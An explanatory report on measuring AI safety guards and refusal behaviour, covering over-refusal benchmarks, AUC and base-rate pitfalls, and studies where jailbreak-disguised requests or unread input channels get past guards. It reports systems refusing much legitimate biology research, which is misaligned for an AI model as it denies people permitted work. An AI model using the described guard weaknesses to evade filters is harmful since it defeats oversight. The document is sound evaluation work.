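Kimi K2.6 ranks first by refusal rate because it refused nearly everything. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate but first by J. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7's higher refusal rate comes almost entirely from extra refusals at the two lower levels. These results cover whole systems, in which the provider's filter and the model itself can both refuse. The dual-use prompts describe research that could be legitimate, so J here measures how sensitive a system is to risk, and a J of 1 isn't necessarily ideal.

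A score that counts false blocks can still miss many of them if the test leaves out the relevant legitimate inputs. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes BELLS, a benchmark for guards. Half of the BELLS score depends on false positives and half on catching harmful prompts, both plain ones and ones inside a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get around safeguards. A guard that blocks everything should therefore get only half marks. But the score excludes harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, because the benchmark's creators considered them ambiguous. As a result, it doesn't penalize guards for flagging everything inside such a template, though the creators found that some commercial guards did this, even with a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

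Publishing the scores of trivial filters makes these problems easier to spot. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for decisions about agents' actions, reports that a gate that always lets the agent proceed would score 52.8%. The models in its test stopped 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed and allowed 1.0% of those they should have stopped, for a J of about 0.71. They therefore lean toward refusal but are far from refusing everything.

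### How far current guards differ

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares current guards on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. The company, which tests AI models, worked with NVIDIA, whose own guards are in the comparison. The headline figure is an average F1, but the report also plots recall (the share of unsafe prompts caught) against specificity (the share of safe prompts allowed). A filter that refused everything would have 100% recall and 0% specificity. Some of the guards catch more unsafe prompts but also block more safe ones, while others miss more unsafe prompts but block fewer safe ones.

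The average F1 also combines datasets on which the same behavior gets very different scores. About 7% of the prompts in the ToxicChat dataset are toxic, so a filter that refuses everything would have an F1 of about 0.13 on it. In XSTest, 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, so the same filter would have an F1 of about 0.62, although its J would be zero on both datasets.

In *TRACE*, Wu and colleagues test 18 guards on a benchmark in which about 57% of the prompts are unsafe. A guard that blocked every prompt would have an F1 of roughly 0.73, and five of the 18 scored 0.67 or lower on prompts. The paper also gives the two error rates for some of the guards. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 have similar F1 scores, 0.70 and 0.67, but Llama Guard 2 wrongly blocks a much larger share of safe content than it misses of unsafe content, and Llama Guard 4 does the reverse.

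The best guard on prompts, PolyGuard-8B, caught 90.4% of the unsafe ones and blocked 9.1% of the safe ones. Its J is 0.81 and its likelihood ratio is about 10, but blocking 9.1% of safe prompts is still far too much for most chatbots. The test may also overstate how well the guards discriminate, because Wu and colleagues took the unsafe prompts from a collection of safety tests and the safe ones from real conversations, so a guard could tell some of them apart by style alone.

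### Six guards on biology tasks

Guards do much worse when harmful requests look ordinary and legitimate ones look alarming. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports an August 2026 test of six guards on 33 "red-team" tasks, each concealing a biological hazard, and 40 routine research tasks. LatchBio runs a platform for evaluating AI agents and helped write the benchmark, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing guards fall short.

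The tasks come from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen subject experts wrote the full set, adapting the routine tasks from published research. Many of the routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen" or "toxin" that might trigger a simple filter. In the red-team tasks, the hazard is usually in an attached data file, not in the request. LatchBio pasted the files into the prompts, ran each task three times per guard and took the majority verdict.

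| Guard | Red-team tasks caught | Routine tasks blocked | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | −0.03 |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 24% | More than 50% | Below −0.26 |

Llama Guard 4 caught by far the most threats in the table, but its likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. Its accuracy on the 73 tasks was 58%, while a filter that allowed everything would have scored 55% by getting the 40 routine tasks right.

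Shieldstral, a guard from Mistral, produces a score, so LatchBio could calculate an AUC. It was 0.41, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, although with so few tasks the difference could be luck. The mean score was 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for red-team tasks, so on average the guard rated legitimate research as more dangerous than the threats. Lowering the threshold couldn't fix this, because the guard would then block more routine work along with any extra threats it caught.

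Llama Guard 4 also labels the category of harm it detects. It applied its weapons label 34 times to legitimate tasks and three times to threats. The guard blocked only 22 routine tasks, so LatchBio seems to have counted repeated runs separately. When the guard caught a threat, it usually applied the label "Code Interpreter Abuse". LatchBio suspects that it was reacting to a script or a data file. If so, even its J of 0.21 overstates how well it recognizes biological hazards.

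Commercial systems show a similar pattern. Wintermute and colleagues ran the full benchmark on 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of red-team tasks, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Across the systems, the two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91. On an ROC plot, such systems would lie near the diagonal or below it.

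These results are strong evidence that the filters respond to surface wording, because the benchmark puts most of the alarming words in the legitimate tasks. We can infer little from them about openly harmful requests, where the same wording would help a filter. LatchBio also gave only two of the six filters a written biosecurity policy. The other four used their own categories of harm, and of these only Llama Guard 4's explicitly mention biological weapons. The post's overall accuracy for Nemotron, roughly 28%, is also inconsistent with the catch and block rates in its table, which imply about 52%.

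### How a high AUC can hide a poor catch rate

A busy service can usually tolerate only a low false-block rate, perhaps 1% or less. AUC covers false-block rates from 0% to 100%, most of which no operator would use. The part of the curve below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area, so a guard could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUC as high as 0.99.

Two hypothetical guards, G and H, both have an AUC of 0.95. Guard G scores 90% of harmful inputs higher than any legitimate input, but scores the other 10% as if they were legitimate. Guard H scores 5% of legitimate inputs higher than every harmful input and the rest lower.

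| Guard | AUC | Highest J at any threshold | Catch rate at a 1% false-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.95 | 0.90 | About 90% |
| H | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |

Guard H is useless to an operator who can accept only 1% false blocks, because it gives its highest scores to some harmless requests. A tester who reports the highest value of J will miss this problem, because guard H reaches that value at a false-block rate of 5%. The tester has to calculate J at the threshold the operator will use.

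Real guards can behave like guard H. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to classify text as safe or unsafe after writing out its reasoning. Averaged over nine datasets, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones at its default threshold. When they raised the threshold to hold false positives to 1%, the catch rate fell to 13.8%. A version that answered without reasoning caught 40.0% at the same false-positive rate, though it was less accurate overall. Reasoning had pushed the scores toward 0 and 1, so many safe texts scored as high as unsafe ones.

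Other detectors have a high AUC but a mediocre catch rate. The screening gate in *BioFirewall* has an AUC of 0.988 and catches 72% of hazards at a 1% false-positive rate. Its test has only 362 harmless records, so about four of them determine where that threshold falls. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity while it works as an agent. One had an AUC of 0.957 but caught only 64% at a threshold meant to keep false positives within 5%. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), detectors with an AUC above 0.96 had catch rates that differed by as much as 34 percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate.

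AUC also can't show that a threshold is badly set, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. If every score rises by 0.2, the ranking stays the same, but many more legitimate inputs cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied guards that read a language model's internal activity. They updated the language model but left the guards and their thresholds unchanged. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no guard's AUC in the main comparison changed by more than 0.0058.

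For these reasons, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) recommends reporting the catch rate at a stated low false-positive rate and using AUC only as a supplement.

### How many blocks are correct when harm is rare

When harmful inputs are rare, even a filter with a high J can block more legitimate inputs than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are harmful. If its filter catches 90% of harmful inputs and, like auto mode, blocks 0.4% of legitimate ones, it will block 90 harmful inputs and about 4,000 legitimate ones.

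| | Inputs | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | About 4,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 4,090 |

Only 90 of the 4,090 blocks, or about 2%, are correct. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. Before the filter runs, the odds that an input is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A block multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 90% ÷ 0.4% = 225, which makes them about 1 to 44.

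On a test set that was half harmful, 99.6% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. The filter's two rates are the same in both cases, and only the mix of inputs differs. For half of its blocks on the service to be correct, the filter would need a false-block rate of about 0.009%.

*StepShield* (2026) considers a milder case in which 8.1% of an agent's runs involve rogue behavior. A detector based on a language model caught 95.4% of the rogue runs with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alerts would be correct. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% with a false-positive rate of 78%, so only 9% of its alerts would be correct. Flagging runs at random would do almost as well, with 8.1% of alerts correct.

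A filter can be good even if only a small share of its blocks are correct. The filter on the million-input service lets 99.6% of legitimate inputs through, and its blocks are correct about 220 times as often as those of a filter that blocks everything. Whether 4,000 false blocks are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. A retry, as in auto mode, does little harm. But if the service suspended a user's account after each block, and every input came from a different user, it would suspend about 44 innocent people for every guilty one.

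## Choosing the legitimate inputs that a filter must let through

A single filter may allow nearly every request for a recipe or cover letter, but block a tenth of the harmless questions that mention killing or drugs and almost every legitimate question about malware. Testers therefore need three main kinds of must-allow control, each to rule out a different alternative explanation for a filter's good results.

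### Ordinary traffic, hard benign inputs and matched pairs

There are three kinds of input: *ordinary traffic*, which is a sample of what people normally send to a service; *hard benign inputs*, which only look harmful; and *matched pairs*. The table's examples are for a filter that should stop people from creating malware.

| Must-allow control | Example | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
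| Ordinary traffic | A request to shorten an email | The filter blocks everything |
| Hard benign input | A question about how to kill a frozen program | The filter blocks alarming words |
| Matched pair | A request to explain how a virus hides, so that a company can remove it, paired with a request to make the same virus harder to detect | The filter blocks everything about malware |

Even if the filter allows the legitimate request in the matched pair, the tester still needs to run the filter on ordinary traffic to measure how often it will interfere with normal use. On most services, few people ask about malware, so a filter could block half of their legitimate questions about it and still have a very low overall false-block rate. Reporting only the overall rate would hide this problem from the security staff who need those answers.

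### How often guards block ordinary prompts

*PGuard* (2026), which introduces an Alibaba guard of the same name, measures how often 14 guards and variants block prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions written by a language model, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. It treats both collections as benign. On Alpaca, 13 of the 14 blocked fewer than 1% of prompts. On WildChat, they blocked between 1.5% and 15%, and the six PGuard variants blocked between 7.0% and 9.6%.

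The machine-written instructions are tidier than what real users type, so they probably understate a guard's false-block rate. WildChat is more realistic, but it includes many sexual and abusive requests that people sent to ChatGPT. Unless the tester removes all of them, correct blocks will be counted as false ones. The actual false-block rate of these guards on ordinary traffic probably lies between the two figures.

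Anthropic has published much lower rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, which mainly screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In January 2025 the company reported that an early version raised the refusal rate on its production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version, or about one request in 2,000, whereas PGuard blocked about one WildChat prompt in 13.

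PGuard looks for 29 categories of risk, including many that come up in everyday conversation, while few people ask a chatbot anything resembling a question about nerve agents. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's guards are 150 times better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A narrow guard can have a very low false-block rate on ordinary traffic and still block much of the legitimate work in its own field, as the original Fable 5 classifier did with biology.

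### XSTest and OR-Bench

Testers use hard benign inputs to check for over-refusal. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, which Weidener and colleagues call the first benchmark dedicated to this problem. It contains 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. Some use a word with a second, harmless meaning, while others use figures of speech or ask about violent events in history. The team also wrote 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts, so that a system can't score well by answering everything.

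OR-Bench followed in 2024 and used a language model to write harmful requests, then rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded alarming. Other language models checked the results and discarded any that still seemed harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts, but language models rather than people decided which ones were safe. Across the 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

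*PGuard* reports how often current guards block the prompts in both benchmarks. The table sets these rates beside those for ordinary prompts.

| Guard | Alpaca | WildChat | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 0.6% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 0.6% | 15.0% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.2% | 10.3% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| PGuard, one variant on Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 7.4% | 10.1% | 2.2% |
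| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.4% | 13.0% | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| SIREN | 3.6% | 6.3% | 25.8% | 19.1% |

None of these guards comes close to refusing everything, but their ranking differs considerably between columns. WildGuard does best on XSTest and much worse on OR-Bench, while YuFeng-XGuard does the reverse. YuFeng-XGuard also blocked a far larger share of WildChat prompts than of OR-Bench prompts, even though the OR-Bench prompts were designed to be difficult. A developer could make any of several guards look like the best by choosing which single column to publish.

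The XSTest column is safer for comparing these guards with one another than with guards in other papers. Each of the 250 safe prompts accounts for 0.4 percentage points, so one pass through them can't produce WildGuard's unrounded rate of 1.07%. The test must have used a different set of prompts or counted them differently.

A guard can do well on XSTest and still block many other legitimate prompts. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard called ARBITER to write a safe and an unsafe interpretation of each prompt before choosing between them. It blocked 12 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (4.8%) and missed 3% of the unsafe ones, and Islam and colleagues conclude that it shows no tendency to over-refuse. But the same version of ARBITER blocked 38.5% of the safe prompts in another dataset, AEGIS 2.0.

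XSTest does expose more extreme failures. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse requests for political manipulation. The share of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% (five prompts) to 74% (185 prompts). Without the safe prompts, the training would have looked like a great success. The study tested a trained model rather than a separate filter, but a filter could produce the same pair of results.

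### A monitor that passed XSTest and blocked the topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether a low false-block rate on XSTest carries over to legitimate requests on a dangerous topic. Schwarz built a monitor for each of five open language models that reads the model's internal activity. To build each one, Schwarz recorded the model's activity on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new prompt's score measures how far its activity lies along that direction. Schwarz set the blocking threshold so that 95 of another 100 harmful prompts scored above it.

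Schwarz then tested the same monitors, at the same thresholds, on XSTest and on 70 matched pairs of requests that a language model had drafted and Schwarz had reviewed by hand. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. The last column of the table gives J on the matched pairs.

| Model behind the monitor | Safe XSTest prompts blocked | Harmless twins blocked | Harmful twins caught | J |
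|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 250 | 69 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 250 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 of 250 | 68 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 250 | 57 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 of 250 | 48 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 0.26 |

Each of these monitors would have had a J above 0.93 with AdvBench for the must-block controls and XSTest for the must-allow controls, but three of them refused almost every input in the matched pairs.

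The monitors did detect some of the difference between the twins. In 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless twin. But a filter compares every request with the same threshold, not with its twin. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 0.9 and 0.8 in a pair about explosives, and 0.6 and 0.5 in a pair about fraud. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about fraud also blocks the harmless one about explosives.

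Moving the threshold helped only partly. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still between 23% and 33% (a J between 0.34 and 0.54). Three other types of classifier trained on the same broad data made the opposite mistake, blocking at most 21% of the harmless twins but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

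Schwarz also built two filters that rely only on vocabulary, one by counting words and short phrases and the other by counting sequences of letters. They blocked only 4.8% and 0.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, so both passed a test that researchers use to catch filters of this kind. But they blocked 66% and 80% of the harmless twins, probably because they had learned the typical wording of AdvBench, which XSTest's short questions don't share. Hard benign inputs can rule out keyword matching only for the words they contain, so a tester should take the alarming words from the must-block controls used on the same filter.

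Such monitors can learn to tell the twins apart. For three of the models, Schwarz trained new classifiers on some of the matched pairs and tested them on others, and they reached an AUC between 0.980 and 0.995. The earlier monitors were trained on broad data that did little to teach them distinctions finer than topic and wording. Schwarz built all of these monitors for the experiment, and the pairs are artificial, so the block rates don't predict how a commercial guard would behave. They do show that a monitor can score almost perfectly on XSTest and still block nearly every legitimate request on a topic.

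### RefusalBench: the same task with a different protein

Weidener and colleagues extended the idea of the matched pair to sets of three. *RefusalBench*, from May 2026, contains 47 such sets, or 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts in a set request the same task, for example a protocol for designing a small protein that binds tightly to a target, and differ mainly in the target:

- In the benign prompt, the target is a human protein with no biosecurity warning.
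- In the borderline prompt, it comes from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- In the dual-use prompt, it comes from an organism that requires level 4 or that the US government regulates as a "select agent", or it is a protein that the database UniProt tags as a toxin.

The researchers sent every prompt five times to each of the 19 models, and other language models graded the answers. The strict refusal rates, which leave out partial answers, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

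The benign prompts make good must-allow controls, and the results show why such controls should cover several tasks as well as several topics. When the target was a human protein, Anthropic's four models together refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 84% of requests to design an enzyme and all requests to make a protein more stable. A tester who asked only about structures would have concluded that these models rarely over-refuse. Other companies' models showed a different pattern. Across all three risk levels, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests for analysis scripts and 57% of requests about structures.

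A tester also has to decide what counts as letting a request through. Across the models, 20% of the answers to benign prompts were refusals, and roughly another 18% hedged or left out important parts. A test that counts only refusals would record that 18% as passes, even though a researcher who receives half a protocol has not really received what they asked for.

RefusalBench's 15 "should-refuse" prompts serve as its must-block controls. They ask for practical help making something dangerous more harmful, and none mentions a defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose. Seven models refused in all 75 trials, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once. Those three also refused almost none of the benign prompts, but this doesn't show that they can tell benign prompts from harmful ones, since they hardly refuse anything.

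### Should a model refuse the dual-use prompts?

Grok 4.20 ranks first by J when the dual-use prompts are counted as requests a model should refuse. Weidener and colleagues also calculated J with the 15 should-refuse prompts instead, which changes the ranking considerably.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | J with dual-use prompts | J with should-refuse prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
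| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.4% | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Nemotron look almost indiscriminate in the third column because they answer most research questions about dangerous organisms. Their results in the fourth column are excellent because they refuse most requests for help in causing harm. This combination is the right behavior for many laboratories.

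There are good reasons to doubt that models should refuse the dual-use prompts. A fixed rule assigned them to that level by organism or toxin tag, regardless of what the user wants to do, and the prompts keep a legitimate research purpose. In the one set that the paper prints, the dual-use prompt is a request for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, and molecules that bind toxins can serve as antidotes. Wintermute and colleagues include a very similar request in their benchmark, for small proteins that bind a cobra toxin, and label it routine because it resembles work on antivenoms. Refusing nearly the same request would therefore count as a catch on one benchmark and a false block on the other.

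The printed dual-use prompt calls its target a "toxin" and a "select agent", so a filter could catch it by searching for those words alone, without processing the rest of the task. Weidener and colleagues checked that no technical keywords appear at only one risk level, but that check evidently didn't cover the descriptions of the targets. J with the dual-use prompts therefore measures how strongly a system reacts to the named target. The researchers acknowledge that only independent experts could say which refusals above the benign level are justified.

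### Research tasks with published precedents

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute and colleagues, July 2026) gives better evidence that its must-allow controls are legitimate, because each of its 61 routine tasks comes with a citation to a published study in which the task would have been relevant. Its 46 red-team tasks are fictional. Nearly every system refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, and the gap grew as the task's biosafety level rose from 1 to 3.

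The routine and red-team tasks are not matched pairs, because the routine tasks contain most of the alarming words. The benchmark therefore works best as a large set of hard benign biology inputs, alongside a separate test of whether a system can find hidden hazards.

Both biology benchmarks test whole systems, so their refusal rates can include refusals by the model as well as blocks by the filter. Wintermute and colleagues could partly separate the two, because providers return a recognizable message when their filter blocks a request. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. But the model never saw the tasks that the filter blocked, so it might refuse far more than 4% without the filter. In RefusalBench, graders attributed 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of stock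 replies, possibly from a filter, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the refusals came from the models themselves.

### When people disagree about what is benign

Somebody has to decide that a must-allow control, such as the cobra toxin, is legitimate, and a developer whose filter blocks it can always reply that the label is wrong. Sometimes the developer will be right. The version of ARBITER that blocked 38.5% of AEGIS 2.0's safe prompts was trained on a different dataset, WildGuardMix. A version that Islam and colleagues trained on AEGIS 2.0 blocked only 13.5%. Part of that difference may be that the people who labeled the two datasets used different standards for what counts as safe.

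Testers can measure the disagreement by having several people label the inputs independently, without seeing the filter's verdicts. The share of inputs on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who call nearly everything benign will agree most of the time even if they never read the inputs. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

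Islam and colleagues' figures can illustrate the calculation, although their two annotators judged the guard's reasoning, not the legitimacy of prompts. One annotator approved 84.5% of 200 reasoning traces, the other approved 85.0%, and they agreed on 95.5%. By chance, both would approve 71.8% of the traces (0.845 × 0.850) and both would reject 2.3% (0.155 × 0.150), so they would agree on about 74.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.955 − 0.742) ÷ (1 − 0.742), or about 0.83, which is still high but less impressive than the raw agreement of 95.5%.

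Readers should check what an agreement figure measures. Weidener and colleagues report that two methods of recognizing refusals agreed on 97.3% of sampled answers (kappa 0.94), which is good evidence that they counted refusals correctly but doesn't show whether the models should have refused.

Disputed labels matter most when the false-block rate is low. If labelers disagree about 5% of the must-allow controls, a false-block rate of 4% might come entirely from mislabeled inputs, but a rate of 69% could not. The simplest remedy is to recalculate the rate without the disputed inputs. Schwarz had a language model label all 900 requests in four collections of matched pairs without seeing the original labels, and it agreed with those labels on 94.2% of the requests. The false-block rates changed by at most 3.6 percentage points when recalculated on only the 402 of 450 pairs in which the model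 confirmed both labels. Mislabeling of that kind can't explain why the monitors blocked most of the harmless requests.

No second person labeled Schwarz's pairs, and an automated judge is a weaker check because it may share the biases of the language models that drafted the requests. The judge's ratings also supported the matching less strongly than the labels. It rated the two requests as having the same topic in 93% of pairs, but the same form in only 72%. Paired requests may therefore differ in how they are phrased as well as in what they ask for.

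Adding more labelers can't resolve every dispute, because the right answer may depend on where the filter is used. López-Ávila and colleagues give the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant built on the same model. Both should answer factual questions about an election, but their operators may set different limits on persuasive writing. A request for a rousing campaign speech could therefore be a must-allow control for one and a must-block control for the other. General-purpose guards may have no category for this distinction. Llama Guard 3's elections category, for example, covers false information about voting but not manipulation.

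The operator should therefore write down what the filter permits before anyone labels the inputs. "Legitimate" then means "permitted by this policy", and a test can show whether the filter follows the policy. The operator and its users still have to argue about whether the policy is too strict. Wintermute and colleagues take a similar view of their routine tasks. They expect each developer to choose its own threshold, and they don't assume that an ideal agent would never refuse these tasks. They add that refusing one means being stricter than the journals that published the underlying methods.

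A broad written policy can also hide overblocking. If an operator's policy bans all of biology, a filter that blocks every biology question will have a false-block rate of zero, and a report that gives the rate without the policy would make the filter look very precise. Publishing some must-allow controls that outsiders labeled under a common standard, such as Wintermute's requirement of a published precedent, lets readers see how much legitimate work the policy excludes.

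### When developers train on the controls

Another objection is that developers can train on any public set of controls, either deliberately or by collecting it with other web text. XSTest has been public since 2023, so a guard may have memorized its safe prompts. But a low false-block rate on XSTest doesn't prove memorization, since Schwarz's monitors blocked almost none of its safe prompts and were trained only on AdvBench and Alpaca.

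Training on the same kind of input is often a good way to improve a filter, as long as the test inputs come from a different source. López-Ávila and colleagues added pairs of harmful and benign political requests to their model's training data. They then tested the model on 1,539 pairs they had made from a separate, older collection of prompts, so it couldn't have improved by memorizing the test. Refusals of the benign requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%, raising J from 0.59 to 0.84.

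Keeping controls secret offers more protection. Wintermute and colleagues have published two of their 107 tasks and restrict access to the rest. Weidener and colleagues have published their 141 main prompts but withhold the 15 should-refuse prompts. For each withheld prompt they publish a hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the text and that changes if the text does, so a researcher who later obtains the prompts can confirm that they are the originals. Both teams restrict access for biosecurity reasons, but this also helps keep the material out of training data.

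When test inputs are secret, outsiders can't dispute their labels. The secrecy also tends not to last. A tester who sends secret prompts to a company's model gives the company a copy, and whether those prompts stay out of future training depends on the company's data policy.

Testers therefore need to renew their controls, which is fairly easy with some benchmarks. RefusalBench fills fixed templates with proteins from public databases, so new proteins would produce new prompts. OR-Bench's automated process could also produce new prompts, although people would still have to check the labels.

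Testers can also use new controls to check whether developers trained a guard on the old ones. Suppose a guard blocks 5 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts but 50 of 250 new prompts in the same ten categories. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the new prompts may be harder. To check, the tester can send both sets to a second guard known not to have been trained on XSTest. If the second guard blocks about the same share of each set, they are probably equally hard, and training on XSTest is the most likely explanation for the first guard's result.

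## Checking that the filter itself made the decision, and on what grounds

A refusal recorded in a test may come from the filter, from the model behind it, or from the *test harness* (the software that sends the inputs and records the results), if the harness logs its own failures as refusals. A tester who attributes every refusal to the filter will misjudge it. Even when the filter made the decision, it may have relied on a part of the input that will be missing or different in real use.

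### Counting blocks, refusals and faults separately

A filter that checks prompts usually returns a fixed message when it blocks one. The model never receives the blocked prompt, so the same prompt can't produce both a block and a refusal by the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, used this to separate blocks from model refusals in stored answers. They counted an answer as a block only if it matched the filter's message exactly, because a search for similar wording would also have picked up the model's own refusals. A language model then judged which of the other answers were refusals.

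Only the people who run a filter know the exact message it returns when it blocks something, so outsiders have to infer a block from other signs. Zhang and colleagues cite Hackett and Garraghan (2026), who used status codes, response times and writing style to tell filter blocks from model refusals with an F1 score of 0.98.

The cause of an empty answer is harder to identify. Some providers return nothing when their own filter blocks a prompt, so Zhang and colleagues counted every empty answer as a refusal. On one set of prompts, between 82% and 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were empty. Counting these as refusals is correct if the provider's filter blocked the prompts, but a dropped connection also leaves an empty answer. Logging the provider's status code beside each answer can usually show which of these happened.

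Faults can also look like wrongful blocks. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes an agent-testing harness in which a tool call that takes more than 30 seconds counts as failed, and the agent continues with an empty result. If a legitimate task then fails, a tester who looks only at the outcome might blame the filter even though it blocked nothing.

One block can also cause many later failures. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a rule-based guard for agents, sorts stopped calls by cause and identifies errors by their messages. In every benign run of its medical tests, the guard refused to let the agent register a patient. Most later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. A raw count of stopped calls would have recorded one decision as several, perhaps dozens.

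### One guard's share of the refusals

Zhang and colleagues calculated how many of a system's refusals came from the guard:

guard's share = guard blocks ÷ (guard blocks + model refusals)

The researchers placed a guard called WildGuard in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral 12B, and sent 100 harmful prompts in each test. The guard, the models and the underlying requests stayed the same, but the results depended on what the guard received.

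| What the guard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request, which came through a channel the guard doesn't read | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The request as an attacker would send it, in disguised form | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in real use, because a deployed guard receives only what the attacker sends. It can occur in a test, because benchmarks often store the plain and disguised versions of a prompt side by side, and the harness may pass the guard the plain one by mistake. When this happened, 1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 25% to 48% when the guard read the prompts as sent. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other harnesses and a benchmark. The mistake would be easy to make in some of them, but they found no published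 result that it had inflated.

The guard's share of refusals does not measure how much harm the guard prevented. In one test with disguised requests, the guard blocked 28 of 100 prompts, but the number of successful attacks fell only from 57 to 48. Most of the blocked prompts would probably have failed without the guard. A tester still needs the filter-off arms of the four-arm design to measure what the guard adds. In the same test, 13 of the 34 answers labeled "model refusal" also contained harmful material, so the label does not show that an answer was harmless.

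A cautious model can also hide the fact that a guard does nothing. When the requests came through the channel that WildGuard doesn't read, InternVL3-8B refused 91 of 100 by itself. With GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that reads both channels, the system refused all 100, and the guard made 99 of those refusals. The two totals look similar, so an operator might think either guard would be adequate.

The difference shows with Pixtral 12B, which answers such requests more readily. With no guard, 60% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 59% with WildGuard and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. An operator who tested WildGuard in front of InternVL3-8B and later switched to Pixtral would see the attack success rate rise from 7% to 59% without changing the filter.

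Zhang and colleagues thought of this analysis after they had collected the first results, which would normally weaken it. They then wrote down two predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations, and both held. A repeat of the main experiment gave nearly the same block counts. Together, these results are good evidence that the share can vary this much. The specific shares come from one guard and two models, so the same values shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

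### One answer to 300 inputs

The same study tested the guards on legitimate inputs. The hard benign inputs are the most difficult prompts in OR-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a worst case rather than an estimate of everyday performance. The table gives block rates on text, with J in percentage points.

| Guard | Harmful blocked | Hard benign blocked | Ordinary benign blocked | J, hard benign | J, ordinary benign |
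|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% | 22 | 87 |
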